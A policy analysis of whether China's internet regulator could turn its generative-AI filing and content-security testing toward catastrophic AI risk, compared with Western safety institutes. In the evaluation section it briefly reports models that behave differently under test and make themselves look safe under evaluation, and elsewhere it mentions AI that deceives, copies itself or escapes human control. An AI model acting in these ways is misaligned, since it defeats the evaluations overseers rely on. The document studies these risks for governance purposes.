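# Redirecting content-security enforcement to catastrophic AI risk: China's internet regulator and Western safety institutes

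## The argument and the institutions it compares

In China, a company must let the authorities test a generative AI service before offering it to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the party-state body that regulates online content, data and public-facing AI services, runs this procedure, called the large-model filing, and can hold a service back until the results satisfy it. The CAC built this power to control content. By contrast, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, but they depend largely on the developers' consent.

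Some researchers who study Chinese AI policy think that China could use its existing content-security enforcement system to address the dangers that Western safety institutes look for. If so, China, which has the most extensive controls on AI output, may also be the closest to enforceable oversight of catastrophic AI risk. Otherwise, an institute that knows how to test models but cannot compel anyone to act may be closer.

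### Content security, catastrophic risk and state capacity

Content security is the Chinese regulatory aim of keeping politically or socially prohibited material out of online services, including the output of AI models. The Chinese word *anquan* can be translated as either "safety" or "security", as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). A Chinese "security assessment" of an AI model may therefore concern political speech, data theft or operators losing control of the system, depending on the context. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a set of CAC standards, released in March 2025 in the name of AI safety, that turn the Party's existing information controls into technical requirements.

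Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI contributes to mass casualties or comparable damage, for example through weapons assistance, cyberattacks or loss of human control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) sets the minimum at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. This threshold is consistent with the most severe tier in China's natural-disaster relief plan and with the definition in Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 law on large AI developers. It is far below human extinction, and an ordinary disaster-management bureaucracy can use it.

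State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. It takes several forms, and one cannot substitute for another. A tax office with the power to freeze any bank account in the country, for example, still lacks the expertise to inspect a nuclear reactor. The CAC clearly has coercive and administrative capacity. Much of the dispute over redirection is about whether it has, or could soon acquire, technical capacity.

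### The case for redirection

Zhang and colleagues make the most detailed proposal. Before launch, Chinese providers already prepare documents on their training data and monitoring plans, and their models must pass an assessment against 31 listed risks, which range from content safety and discrimination to commercial fairness and service reliability. The proposal would add a frontier safety policy to the documents and tests for catastrophic risk to the assessment. A frontier safety policy is a developer's written commitment to test for dangerous capabilities and to take stated precautions when a model crosses a threshold. Miles Kodama, a co-author speaking only for himself, argues that a state that can hold companies to a list of 31 risks can also oblige them to write a safety policy and run some tests for biological danger. He considers the content rules far more onerous than anything Europe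 or America requires to address catastrophic risk.

A more guarded version of the argument appeared in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2024. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous contributor, Bit Wise, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the filing. Scholars disagreed at the time over whether companies merely registered their models or in effect had to obtain a licence. Bit Wise thought the answer mattered well beyond censorship, because a licensing system could become "a more formidable instrument for governing future frontier AI risks". (A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at the time.) The idea goes back at least to 2023, when Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* described the algorithm registry, an older and lighter filing system, as reusable "regulatory scaffolding". Sheehan argued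 that each new rule leaves officials with tools and know-how that make the next one easier to develop.

The argument holds only if the power exists, it can be transferred to a new purpose, and the Chinese state would want to transfer it.

There is good evidence that China's regulators can stop a model from launching. The filing requirement rests on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. The Measures are binding and were issued jointly by seven national authorities, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). Bit Wise found that regulators get access to models before launch and can keep them offline. But the Measures cover only services offered to the public, not internal research and use. That limit makes sense for censorship, since forbidden text does no political harm while it stays on a developer's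 own servers. A model that can design a pathogen or evade the people running it, however, may be dangerous before launch.

Transferability is harder to judge. Regulators have reused their tools. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, lists a labelling system for AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots and emerging safeguards on AI agents, all built with instruments that first served information control. The labelling and chatbot rules, though, still govern what reaches the user, which is the CAC's usual domain. Only the rules on agents come close to addressing loss of control, and they are the least developed. In 2023 Sheehan also warned that the CAC's lead among Chinese agencies might weaken as regulation moved away from online content. Zhang and colleagues concede that the present rules mainly target content-level and security-related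 harms. The record so far shows that the regulator can extend a procedure quickly, but not that it can tell whether a model would help somebody culture a virus.

Official statements about what the state wants tend to support the proponents. Zhang and colleagues cite a Politburo study session of April 2025 at which Xi Jinping called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, and a national emergency plan from the same year that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), The Straits Times reports that when researchers at the American developer Anthropic warned in 2026 that AI could escape human control, Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks. Yet Elmgren, Singer and Guest conclude in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) that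 frontier safety comes second to AI development and economic growth. The state-led safety benchmark described in Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) addresses real but not catastrophic problems, such as data leaks and hallucinations. Redirection would work only if the government were willing to delay a leading Chinese model over a biology test, and it could sincerely want AI to be safe without being willing to do that.

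Proponents also point to how little Chinese companies do voluntarily. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Nine of those 31 had results out by launch day. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which takes the count from Reuters, adds that companies may have tested in private. Most of the 857 were almost certainly not frontier models, so the figure is better evidence of how often companies publish results than of how much danger went unexamined.

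On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek, one of the leading developers, published a summary of a policy on systemic risk that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company sorts each model into one of three tiers per risk area by comparing it with what is already available. The lowest tier is for models weaker than the best open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The highest is for models that match or exceed the frontier. An internal committee must approve any release of weights for models in the upper two tiers. Kodama's complaint that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy is now out of date. His case for a legal mandate still holds, because DeepSeek sets the tiers itself and fills the committee from its own departments,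 inviting outside experts when it sees a need. Because the tiers are relative, the threshold for extra scrutiny also rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

### The institutions and the gap between them

Besides the CAC, several Chinese bodies work on AI standards and safety. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical standards behind the CAC's AI rules. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, worked with TC260 on the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document whose listed risks include weapons proliferation and loss of control. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, evaluates models among other work. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published its own framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results. The China AI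 Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is presented abroad as China's counterpart to the safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and had no dedicated staff or budget when Elmgren and colleagues examined it in October 2025.

On the Western side, AISI is the British government's testing body, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. Both date from 2023, and Sheehan described their core mission in 2024 as advancing the testing of frontier systems for safety risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models.

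The sharpest challenge to the redirection argument comes from a paper that was not written as a response to it. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis in July 2026, explains why talks between Washington and Beijing on AI safety would be hard to turn into results. It traces much of the difficulty to an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that those who can evaluate frontier models are not those with power over them. CAISI has more testing expertise than any other part of the US government, but it does not license models or control their release, and the leading developers work with it voluntarily. In China the CAC has authority over algorithms, data and online content, but no single body both specialises in frontier risk and holds power across the relevant domains. The technical institutes that could assess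 models may have no say over national-security priorities, and they do not seem to work as closely with developers as CAISI does.

The analysis leaves out Britain, though AISI depends on consent and so is in much the same position as CAISI. The CAC would have to acquire expertise or borrow it from institutes it does not run, while the Western bodies would need authority, which legislatures and presidents grant reluctantly. This difference is important for the redirection argument. Kodama's inference assumes that expertise is the easier of the two to get.

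### Conversion

Political scientists have terms for the kind of institutional change the proponents suggest. Mahoney and Thelen's 2010 essay, *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, distinguishes four types. In displacement, new rules replace the old ones. In layering, reformers add new rules to old ones that stay in place. In drift, the rules stay the same but changing circumstances alter their effect. In conversion, the rules also stay formally the same, but people exploit their ambiguities to put them to new purposes. One of the essay's examples is the YMCA, which began with a mainly religious mission and became a broad community organisation. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives a less encouraging example. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts, but corporations then persuaded federal courts to use it against labour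 unions.

Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion where officials have wide discretion in interpreting the rules and opponents have little power to veto a change. The CAC comfortably meets the first condition. Bit Wise's lawyers described procedures that were poorly formalised and constantly changing, and the double meaning of *anquan* allows almost any reading of "security assessment". Whether opponents could veto a change is less clear, since the ministries responsible for industry, science, policing and economic planning all have a stake in frontier AI.

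By this strict definition, the proposal from Zhang and colleagues is mostly layering, because it adds a document and a set of tests to the existing requirements. Pure conversion would mean CAC officials deciding, without changing the text, that a security assessment now includes biological weapons. A looser definition is more useful for comparing the two institutional bases. In this sense, conversion means using an existing institution's powers, staff and procedures for a purpose it was not built for, whether or not anyone adds rules. Western governments can do this too. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

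The alternative is to build a new body, as Britain and the United States did in 2023. China looked ready to follow in July 2024, when the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy, called for a system to supervise AI safety. Many observers expected a Chinese testing institute, but Elmgren and colleagues write that what has emerged so far is closer to a platform for engagement with foreigners. A new body has a suitable mission and staff hired for it, but it usually has to ask for its powers one at a time. An existing regulator given the task already has powers, though it also keeps its old workload. In 2024, nobody had yet asked the CAC to consider pathogens, and it was already struggling to keep up with the volume of filings, according to one of Bit Wise's lawyers.

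### What oversight has to do

Whichever route a government takes, oversight of catastrophic risk comes down to six functions:

1. See the model. The overseer needs access before the danger arises, which may mean before launch, and often deeper access than a chat window gives.
2. Test it. Competent people run dangerous-capability evaluations, which establish whether a model can do something that could lead to catastrophe, whatever it answers when asked politely.
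3. Set a threshold. Somebody decides, preferably in advance, which results are too dangerous to accept without further safeguards.
4. Block or condition release. The overseer can stop a launch, delay it or attach requirements to it.
5. Watch it afterwards. Users find new ways to draw out a model's abilities, and developers update their products, so a result from launch day goes stale.
6. Punish breaches. A company that hides a result or ignores a condition loses more than it gains.

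One agency need not perform all six functions. Zhang and colleagues would let developers run the tests themselves, although they acknowledge that self-auditing invites underreporting. Which body performs each function matters less than whether a laboratory's findings reach an official who can act on them and who understands them well enough to defend a decision against a company that disagrees. The fourth function is unusually demanding for open-weight models. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw the model from those who have downloaded it, and a regulator that approved the release by mistake can do little to monitor the model or shut it down.

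## How China's filing system admits or blocks a model

The CAC's power over a launch comes from Article 17 of the Interim Measures, the 2023 rules on public generative AI services. The article requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" (Bit Wise's translation) to carry out a security assessment under existing state rules and file their algorithms with the regulator.

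This trigger is older than the chatbots it now covers. Sheehan traces the term "algorithmic recommendation" in Chinese state media to 2017, when the Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because their algorithms chose what each user read, which threatened the Party's ability to set the public agenda. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and rules on synthetic media in January 2023. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), explains that both sets of rules contain the same trigger. On a plain reading, a service has "public opinion properties" if it can influence what many people think, and a capacity for "social mobilization" if it can get them to act together. Officials apply the phrase to nearly every generative AI product that the public can use, including image generators and models that outside developers reach through an API, a connection that lets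 one program use another. Even a weak poem generator with a public website meets the trigger, because the trigger depends on a service's audience.

### From application to launch

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to offer the public a chatbot. Most of what outsiders know about the filing process it would go through comes from lawyers Bit Wise interviewed between April and June 2024. The lawyers contradicted one another on several points, so the order of the steps is more certain than the details.

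The company begins with the ordinary algorithm registration, which the CAC set up in 2022 for recommendation algorithms. It reports its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm and the text it proposes to publish, and attaches a report on its own security. Sheehan says developers must also disclose which datasets they trained on. The 2022 rules let companies file up to ten working days after launch, which suits a record of services already running. The lawyers called the step easy and largely a formality. A company that also sells its model to other businesses may register twice, once as a service provider and once as "technology support", as Baidu did with its ERNIE model.

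Many algorithms need only the first procedure, but a public chatbot also goes through a second, the large-model filing. Officials did not use that name for it in 2024. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one lawyer said. Some of Bit Wise's sources thought the company applies for this filing, while others thought it waits for the CAC to ask.

The company now submits a fuller set of documents, including a security self-assessment, the service agreement, the rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also opens test accounts for the provincial cyberspace office so that officials can try the chatbot before the public does. Some sources said provincial officials run the tests themselves, while others said they only forward documents to the central CAC. Practice may differ by province. Several lawyers had heard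 that the CAC used outside agencies for testing, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. Everyone interviewed agreed that content security is the top priority in these tests.

An official with a test account sees roughly what a customer sees, filters included. That is enough to catch forbidden answers, but it makes it hard to learn what the model could do without the filters. None of the lawyers described officials inspecting the model's weights or asking for an unfiltered version.

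If the answers are unacceptable, the company fine-tunes the model (trains it further on selected examples) and the officials test it again, which can take several rounds. Once the CAC is satisfied, the provincial office announces the filing and the central office adds it to a national list that it updates every few months. The company must then display the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page. The CAC seems to stay in contact with the company after launch, much as it does with social media platforms, and this is the closest the system comes to monitoring a model over time.

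Each filing covers a service in a particular setting. In November 2026, for example, Apple completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline that appeared with 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Filing by setting makes sense for regulating content, since a new device can mean a new audience. An overseer worried about weapons would want the record tied to the underlying model, because the model has the same chemistry capabilities on a phone and a laptop.

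### Registration or licence

Two scholars reached nearly opposite conclusions about this system. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who had observed that many AI firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and didn't need a licence before launch. Sheehan found that regulators ran the procedure more like a licensing regime, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

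The wording of the rules supports Zhang, because Article 17 refers to filing and takes the procedure from rules that let a company launch first and report afterwards. But the lawyers' accounts support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. Bit Wise found that two procedures run side by side and are both called *beian*, or "filing". This may explain part of the disagreement, since the algorithm registration is paperwork, while in the large-model filing officials test a product and keep it offline until it passes.

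By 2024 the large-model filing was in practice a licence, and the CAC alone enforced it. In the summer of 2023, the state had temporarily relied on a 2018 assessment for new technologies, which also involved the police.

Because the licence is informal, officials have the discretion they would need to redirect enforcement to catastrophic risk, but they could use the same discretion to drop a test. Guidelines cover the documents a company submits, but the CAC has published no account of what its inspectors test, so it could start or stop asking about pathogens without announcing the change. An official who wanted to hold back a leading company's model over a biology result would also have no published threshold to cite, and the company would have strong reason to complain to ministries that give growth higher priority.

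### The count, the backlog and the missing failures

By August 2024, 190 services had completed the filing, and the number has since grown more than sixfold. In 2025, 446 services filed and local offices registered another 330 apps under a lighter procedure, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest count is in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (November 20, 2026).

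| Date | Services filed | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

(The figures for 2024 are the totals for the end of 2025 minus that year's additions.)

The list includes only models that passed. One of Bit Wise's lawyers pointed out that a company cannot really fail, because it can adjust a model that does not pass and try again. Some companies may repeat this process for a long time without outsiders knowing. Outsiders also cannot work out a failure rate from the number of models in existence, because some models may never have been meant for the public. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models, of which about 45 percent had been filed, but 60 of them were built by academic institutions that may not have planned to release them.

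This secrecy does the regulator little harm in censorship, but it would waste information about catastrophic risk. If reviewers held a model back because it gave sound advice on growing a virus, rival developers and foreign governments would not learn from the list that a model of that size and type could give such advice.

In 2024, according to one lawyer, the CAC was considering limiting the full procedure to a smaller group of high-risk models to relieve its overloaded reviewers. It had just relaxed its reviews of data exports, partly because of a similar backlog. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process for large models" and reduce companies' compliance costs.

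Many services now use a lighter procedure. An app that calls a model already on the list, through an API or otherwise, registers with the local cyberspace office instead of going through the national filing. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 such apps, while 133 services completed the full filing. That is still more than two full filings a day, counting weekends and the October holiday. The work is unevenly spread, with Beijing accounting for 30 percent of filed models, according to the city government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). The CAC does not publish waiting times or staff numbers, so the faster pace could come from more reviewers, more practice or less thorough reviews.

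This simplification sorts products by whose model they use, whereas the risk-based version the lawyer described would have sorted them by danger. It is reasonable for content, since an app built on a model that produces acceptable content will mostly do the same. It is less safe for dangerous capabilities, because an app can connect an approved model to tools that the model's developer never tested it with, such as software for running code or designing molecules. If the CAC added a serious biology test, it could hardly run it on 133 services every two months. It would first need a way to pick out the few models near the frontier, which neither procedure provides.

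### Sanctions after launch

Besides requiring filings, the CAC enforces its rules through campaigns against products already in use. In July 2026 it announced the results of the first phase of a campaign to clean up "disorder" in AI applications. Officials had dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所. In February the firm had reported a crackdown on false information that circulated without an AI label. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) links the tougher enforcement of 2026 to the labelling requirements and to new rules for particular sectors.

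The campaign's 14,000 offenders far outnumber the 2,200 services and apps that had filed or registered even by the end of October. Unless the campaign counted many versions of the same product separately, most of the offenders had neither filed nor registered. So the filing system misses many products even in the CAC's own field, and the regulator compensates with enforcement campaigns afterwards.

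Sweeps work tolerably well for content, because officials can delete a post or pull an app, and a few days' delay does limited political harm. They work badly for a model that has already told someone how to make a nerve agent. The totals also combine mild and severe penalties, and most of the products were presumably obscure. The state loses almost nothing by removing an unknown app from a store, but it would lose a lot by suspending the country's best model over a concealed test result, and the campaign offers no precedent for doing so.

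### Models that never reach the filing

The Measures do not cover internal use, so a better test at filing would do nothing about a model that is stolen, or that helps the developer's own staff write malicious code, months before launch. At most, the test would reveal a capability just before public launch, after it had existed inside the company for some time. The same gap exists for models that universities keep for research. To close it, the authorities would have to replace the trigger in Article 17 with one based on the model itself, such as the computing power used to train it or the developer's early results.

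The rules on synthetic media require both companies that supply the technology and those that serve users to register their algorithms, so many enterprise products appear in the older registry. It is less clear whether they also go through the large-model filing. Bit Wise heard anecdotes of officials including some enterprise-only products in that filing, but concluded that consumer products faced significantly higher hurdles and that some companies might shift towards business customers as a result.

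A company often sells businesses the same model that powers its public chatbot, with different settings and fewer filters. If officials tested the underlying model at the filing, the results would also apply to most enterprise versions, except those that customers had trained further on their own data. Results from today's test of the finished chatbot are much less applicable, because the enterprise version may lack the keyword list that stopped the chatbot from answering. A company that sold only to businesses could still avoid the test altogether.

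Companies can also get around the filing system by launching abroad, and Bit Wise thought some might do so while they waited for a result in China. A Chinese regulator concerned with what Chinese citizens read can accept that, but a cyberattack or an epidemic that began with a foreign user could still reach China. A better test would catch these models only if companies had to pass it before launching anywhere, which Article 17 does not require.

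### Weights that anyone can download

Open-weight models are harder to regulate through filing, and many of China's best models are open. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and uploaded the full weights eleven days later (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). A developer that also runs its model as a public chatbot in China must file the chatbot. But Article 17 covers services, and weights posted on a foreign website are not obviously a service.

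The Chinese state has strong reasons to tolerate open releases. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, and open release lets developers around the world improve their models. It also gives Chinese chipmakers models to design for, and lets the government, banks and the military run models offline on classified data. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds a commercial motive. A company short of chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model, and an open release brings it attention, investors and staff without the same demand on its chips. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba, which has opened most of its Qwen family, sells Qwen 3 Max only through its API.

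Chinese scholars have debated which AI technology should be open. In May 2026, at a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Basic open-source technology would need only a filing. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology bearing on national security would in principle stay closed. The scholar Huang Li calls for a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, including any that could help someone work out how to synthesise the components of chemical or biological weapons.

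The two proposals would restrict different models. Chen's tiers are based on strategic value, so a model could be placed in the top tier because the state wants to keep it from rivals, while Huang's list is based on danger. A second-rate model with extensive knowledge of toxicology might pass easily under Chen's scheme but fail under Huang's. When Cheung and Wang wrote in August, tiered control had appeared in legal scholarship and on a state television commentary account, but not in legislation.

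An engineer at Zhipu, one of the leading open-weight developers, gave Cheung and Wang the main argument for leaving releases alone. The engineer said that publishing the weights changes little, because few actors have the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and the one country that does, the United States, already has better models. This argument is reasonable for mass cyberattacks or propaganda, which need a model to run continuously. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because a small group with rented servers might need only a few hundred good answers.

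A better test before upload would help most with open models, if the authorities made passing it a condition of release. The test would have to measure what a model can do after someone has trained away its refusals, since any competent user can do that to a downloaded copy. It would also have to be right the first time. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some judgments may be wrong, and that an open model cleared under a poorly set threshold spreads worldwide.

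A test at filing cannot stop the spread of weights that have already been released. Developers have made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and neither Alibaba nor the CAC can track where the copies go. Hospitals and network defenders could still use tests of the original model to learn what to prepare for.

### What the October 2026 export controls change

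China's commerce ministry also took up the problem on October 16, 2026. Together with the science ministry, it proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until November 15. Effective immediately and until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign party take control of its owner.

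The proposed bans come closer to addressing catastrophic risk than anything in Article 17. The ministry would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding software vulnerabilities, according to its spokesperson's interview in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The ministry says non-state groups or malicious actors could use such technology against critical infrastructure. Other entries protect secrets. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technologies of models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence and core government work. At least for malicious code, a Chinese authority has proposed a trigger that depends on what the technology can do, regardless of its effect on public opinion.

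The exceptions are wide, however. Open-source releases of AI technology would qualify for automatic licensing, which the spokesperson described as close to approval on submission. The catalogue would not cover technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would also not cover foreign access through APIs, websites and apps, so a company could still launch a chatbot abroad before filing one at home.

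In the first known cases, DeepSeek and a rival developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by October 22, six days after the announcement, according to a state media account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The evidence so far supports the statement by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

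The effect of the ban on technology that generates malicious code depends largely on how officials interpret it. Any strong general-purpose coding model can write malware if someone removes its safeguards. Applying the ban to all such models could stop the release of China's best open weights, while limiting it to systems built for attack would hardly affect them. The spokesperson said that most of the listed technologies come with specific technical indicators, which should leave less room for interpretation, provided the indicators can be measured.

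The export registration now in force does not require any measurement of a model's capabilities. The Ministry of Commerce asks for the names of the exporter and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. A ministry can see from the form who is sending what to whom, but not whether a model would help someone attack a power grid. A dangerous-capability test would provide that information, and the CAC's filing process would be one place to run it. But the commerce and science ministries decide on exports, so a test result from the filing would protect anyone from a dangerous open release only if CAC officials passed it to the ministries before the upload and they were willing to give up near-automatic approval for that model.

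## What content-security tests measure and what dangerous-capability tests need

Before a company applies for the large-model filing, it tests its own service against the national standard GB/T 45654-2025. TC260 proposed the standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and it took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) explains that companies have to follow it in practice because they must submit their keyword lists and test questions when they register. The standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that the government can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

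### The 31 risks and the pass marks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power, promoting ethnic hatred or spreading harmful false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two are content that is badly wrong and content too unreliable to help the user, and they apply to services with higher safety demands, such as medical advice and automatic control.

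None of the 31 items mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. An official acting against a chatbot for explaining how to make a nerve agent could probably cite the items on terrorism, national security or physical health. But a company can cover those items with questions about extremist slogans, without asking its model about chemistry.

The standard's forerunner, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for these risks. The passage does not appear in the draft national standard that TC260 later published, or in the final version.

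Most of the required tests are sampling exercises.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample, size not fixed | No more than 5 percent illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type (text, images, audio, video) | At least 96 percent acceptable |
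| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of each type | At least 98 percent acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90 percent free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5 percent refused |

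The company also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it weekly. The list needs at least 200 keywords for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but it doesn't need any for the other 14 risks. The main question bank holds at least 50 questions on each core-values or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others, and the company updates it monthly.

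The questions a model must answer cover subjects including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. Without these questions, a company could pass the test by training its model to refuse every political question.

The 90 percent mark applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a company cannot reach it by adding an output filter. This makes the test closer to a capability test than the filing is, since officials try the filtered product in the filing. But the company has already trained the model to avoid forbidden content.

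### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Amazon ran one of the largest published dangerous-capability evaluations on a model it had not yet released. In the evaluation, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and 67 specialists graded them (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*).

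The evaluators began with a threat model, a description of who might misuse the AI, how, and for what purpose. For biology, they chose someone who had passed at least one college course in a relevant life science but had no degree in one. This hypothetical attacker worked alone with $7,500 and aimed to cause at least 100 casualties. Choosing a different attacker could have changed the result, since a model that is useless to a virologist may still help a student.

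They then designed tasks based on the threat. Each participant received a fixed scenario and wrote a plan that ran from getting the materials to avoiding detection. Nobody carried out any part of a plan.

Evaluators also have to draw out a model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation, because a low score may only reflect poor prompting. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models working alone often beat novices using models, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. Results also vary from one attempt to the next. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the American developer's new open-weight model, Beam, an average score of 27.9 percent on a task that involves getting a DNA order past security screening. When the evaluators counted only the best of three attempts at each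 target, the score rose to 51.6 percent, and Beam moved from eleventh to fifth among 13 models.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives this as a possible reason for a dip in the results of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Researchers at Fudan University, which helped draft the Chinese standard, found that more capable models were more likely to make themselves look safe under evaluation, according to *AI Safety in China #21*.

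Amazon measured the model's uplift, which is how much it improved plans over those made with only ordinary internet search. In the biology part of the study, 49 people planned with the model from the start, and 90 had only internet search. Half of those 90 then revised their plans with the model's help in a second session. At least two technical specialists and two specialists in terrorism or security operations scored each plan without knowing whether a model had helped.

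The evaluators set a threshold before they saw the results. A score had to show a statistically significant improvement of at least 10 percent of its range, for both new and revised plans.

By this test, the model provided uplift only on radiological weapons. In biology, the specialists rated its instruction as expert-level or better in 19 percent of cases, but the plans were not materially better than those written with internet search. Amazon then trained the model against the radiological weaknesses, updated its content filters and repeated the evaluation, and the new version stayed below the thresholds. Because the retest covered a model with new safeguards, it is weaker evidence about what someone could do with stolen weights.

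Someone with a good plan may also be unable to carry it out in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. But on computer-based biology tasks, Zhang's team found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. An evaluator who had seen only the computer-based results would have badly overestimated what the trial's novices could do in the laboratory. The trial used models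 from mid-2025, and newer ones may well help more.

### Refusal and capability

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines requests. A developer can raise it by training the model to refuse, and a user can lower it by training the refusals out, but the model's underlying capability stays much the same.

Reflection AI measured both knowledge and refusals in 13 open-weight models. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, five models scored between 60 and 61 percent, about twice the reference score of 31 percent for human experts. One of the five was Beam, which refused 64.6 percent of the high-risk requests in a separate biology test. The other four were Chinese models from Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and none of them refused more than 35.9 percent. A regulator looking only at refusals would think Beam was much the safest of the five, even though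 all five scored about the same on the knowledge test.

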